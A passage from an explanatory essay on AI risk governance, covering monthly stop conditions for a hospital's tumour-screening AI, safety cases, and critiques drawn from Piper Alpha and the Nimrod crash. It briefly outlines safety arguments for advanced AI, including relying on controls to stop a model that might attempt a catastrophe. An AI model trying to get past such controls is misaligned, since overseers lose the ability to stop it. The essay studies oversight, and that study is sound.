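The hospital group could write a stop condition for its diagnostic AI. Suppose that every month it runs the AI on 100 recent scans in which doctors have confirmed a tumour. The AI normally misses 5% of them. Under the rule, if the AI misses ten or more, the head of radiology must switch it off and doctors must read every scan until the supplier has found the cause. An AI working normally would trigger the rule by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If a new scanner raised the miss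 rate to 15%, the first monthly test would have about a 94% chance of triggering the rule.

This rule is better than the entry's original mitigation, an incident team that could act only after somebody had noticed the missed tumours. But it works because the group has confirmed tumours to test against, can tolerate a month of errors and has doctors who can take over. It also needs a head of radiology who will switch off a popular machine when the department is busy. The group can make that decision easier by arranging the extra doctors' hours beforehand.

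For frontier AI, a month of errors may be too many, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to dispute the result. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 under a rule it had written the year before. This is some evidence that stop conditions can work even under competition, although OpenAI itself decided when the work could resume.

### Safety cases

At least when a regulator requires it, a safety case has a built-in stop condition, because the operator can't begin until somebody accepts the argument that the system is safe enough. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The government made companies explain why their platforms were safe, rather than only checking that they had followed a set of rules.

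A safety case is also structured differently from a register. It starts with a claim, such as "this AI is safe enough to use for screening scans in these hospitals", then sets out narrower claims that together support it, and the evidence for those. A register lists mitigations such as encryption and an incident team without explaining whether they are enough, whereas a safety case must include an argument that they are, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

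This also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If the top claim depends on five narrower, independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A register listing five mitigations, each "95% effective", would look very reassuring.

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted possible arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy and so would not try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test. It also covers some unlisted risks, because if a model can't help with any serious cyberattack, the developer doesn't need to list the attacks. But this argument gets harder to make as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make it for cyberattacks once it could not rule out that Astra had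 reached the company's Critical level. It then had to rely on controls, and a developer can't show that controls are sufficient without listing what they must stop.

Critics object that safety cases miss unknown risks just as registers do. Any argument that a developer has dealt with every serious hazard assumes that it has found them all, which no evidence can establish. The objection is correct, but a safety case at least states this assumption. If a reviewer thinks it only 80% likely that the developer has found every serious hazard, the reviewer can't be more than 80% confident that all of them have been dealt with, however good the mitigations are.

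A more damaging objection is that people write safety cases to reach a conclusion they already hold. Nancy Leveson (2011) warned that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. They had included the risk of fire in the area where this one probably began, but had misjudged it. A safety case can therefore become a formality, just as a register can, and it costs much more to produce.

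Leveson's remedy is to have people try to show that the system is unsafe. The hospital group could do this for its diagnostic AI by paying a second team to look for flaws in the argument before the board votes on it. The easiest claim to challenge would be that the group had identified every serious hazard, since three of last year's 12 incidents had no entry in the register.
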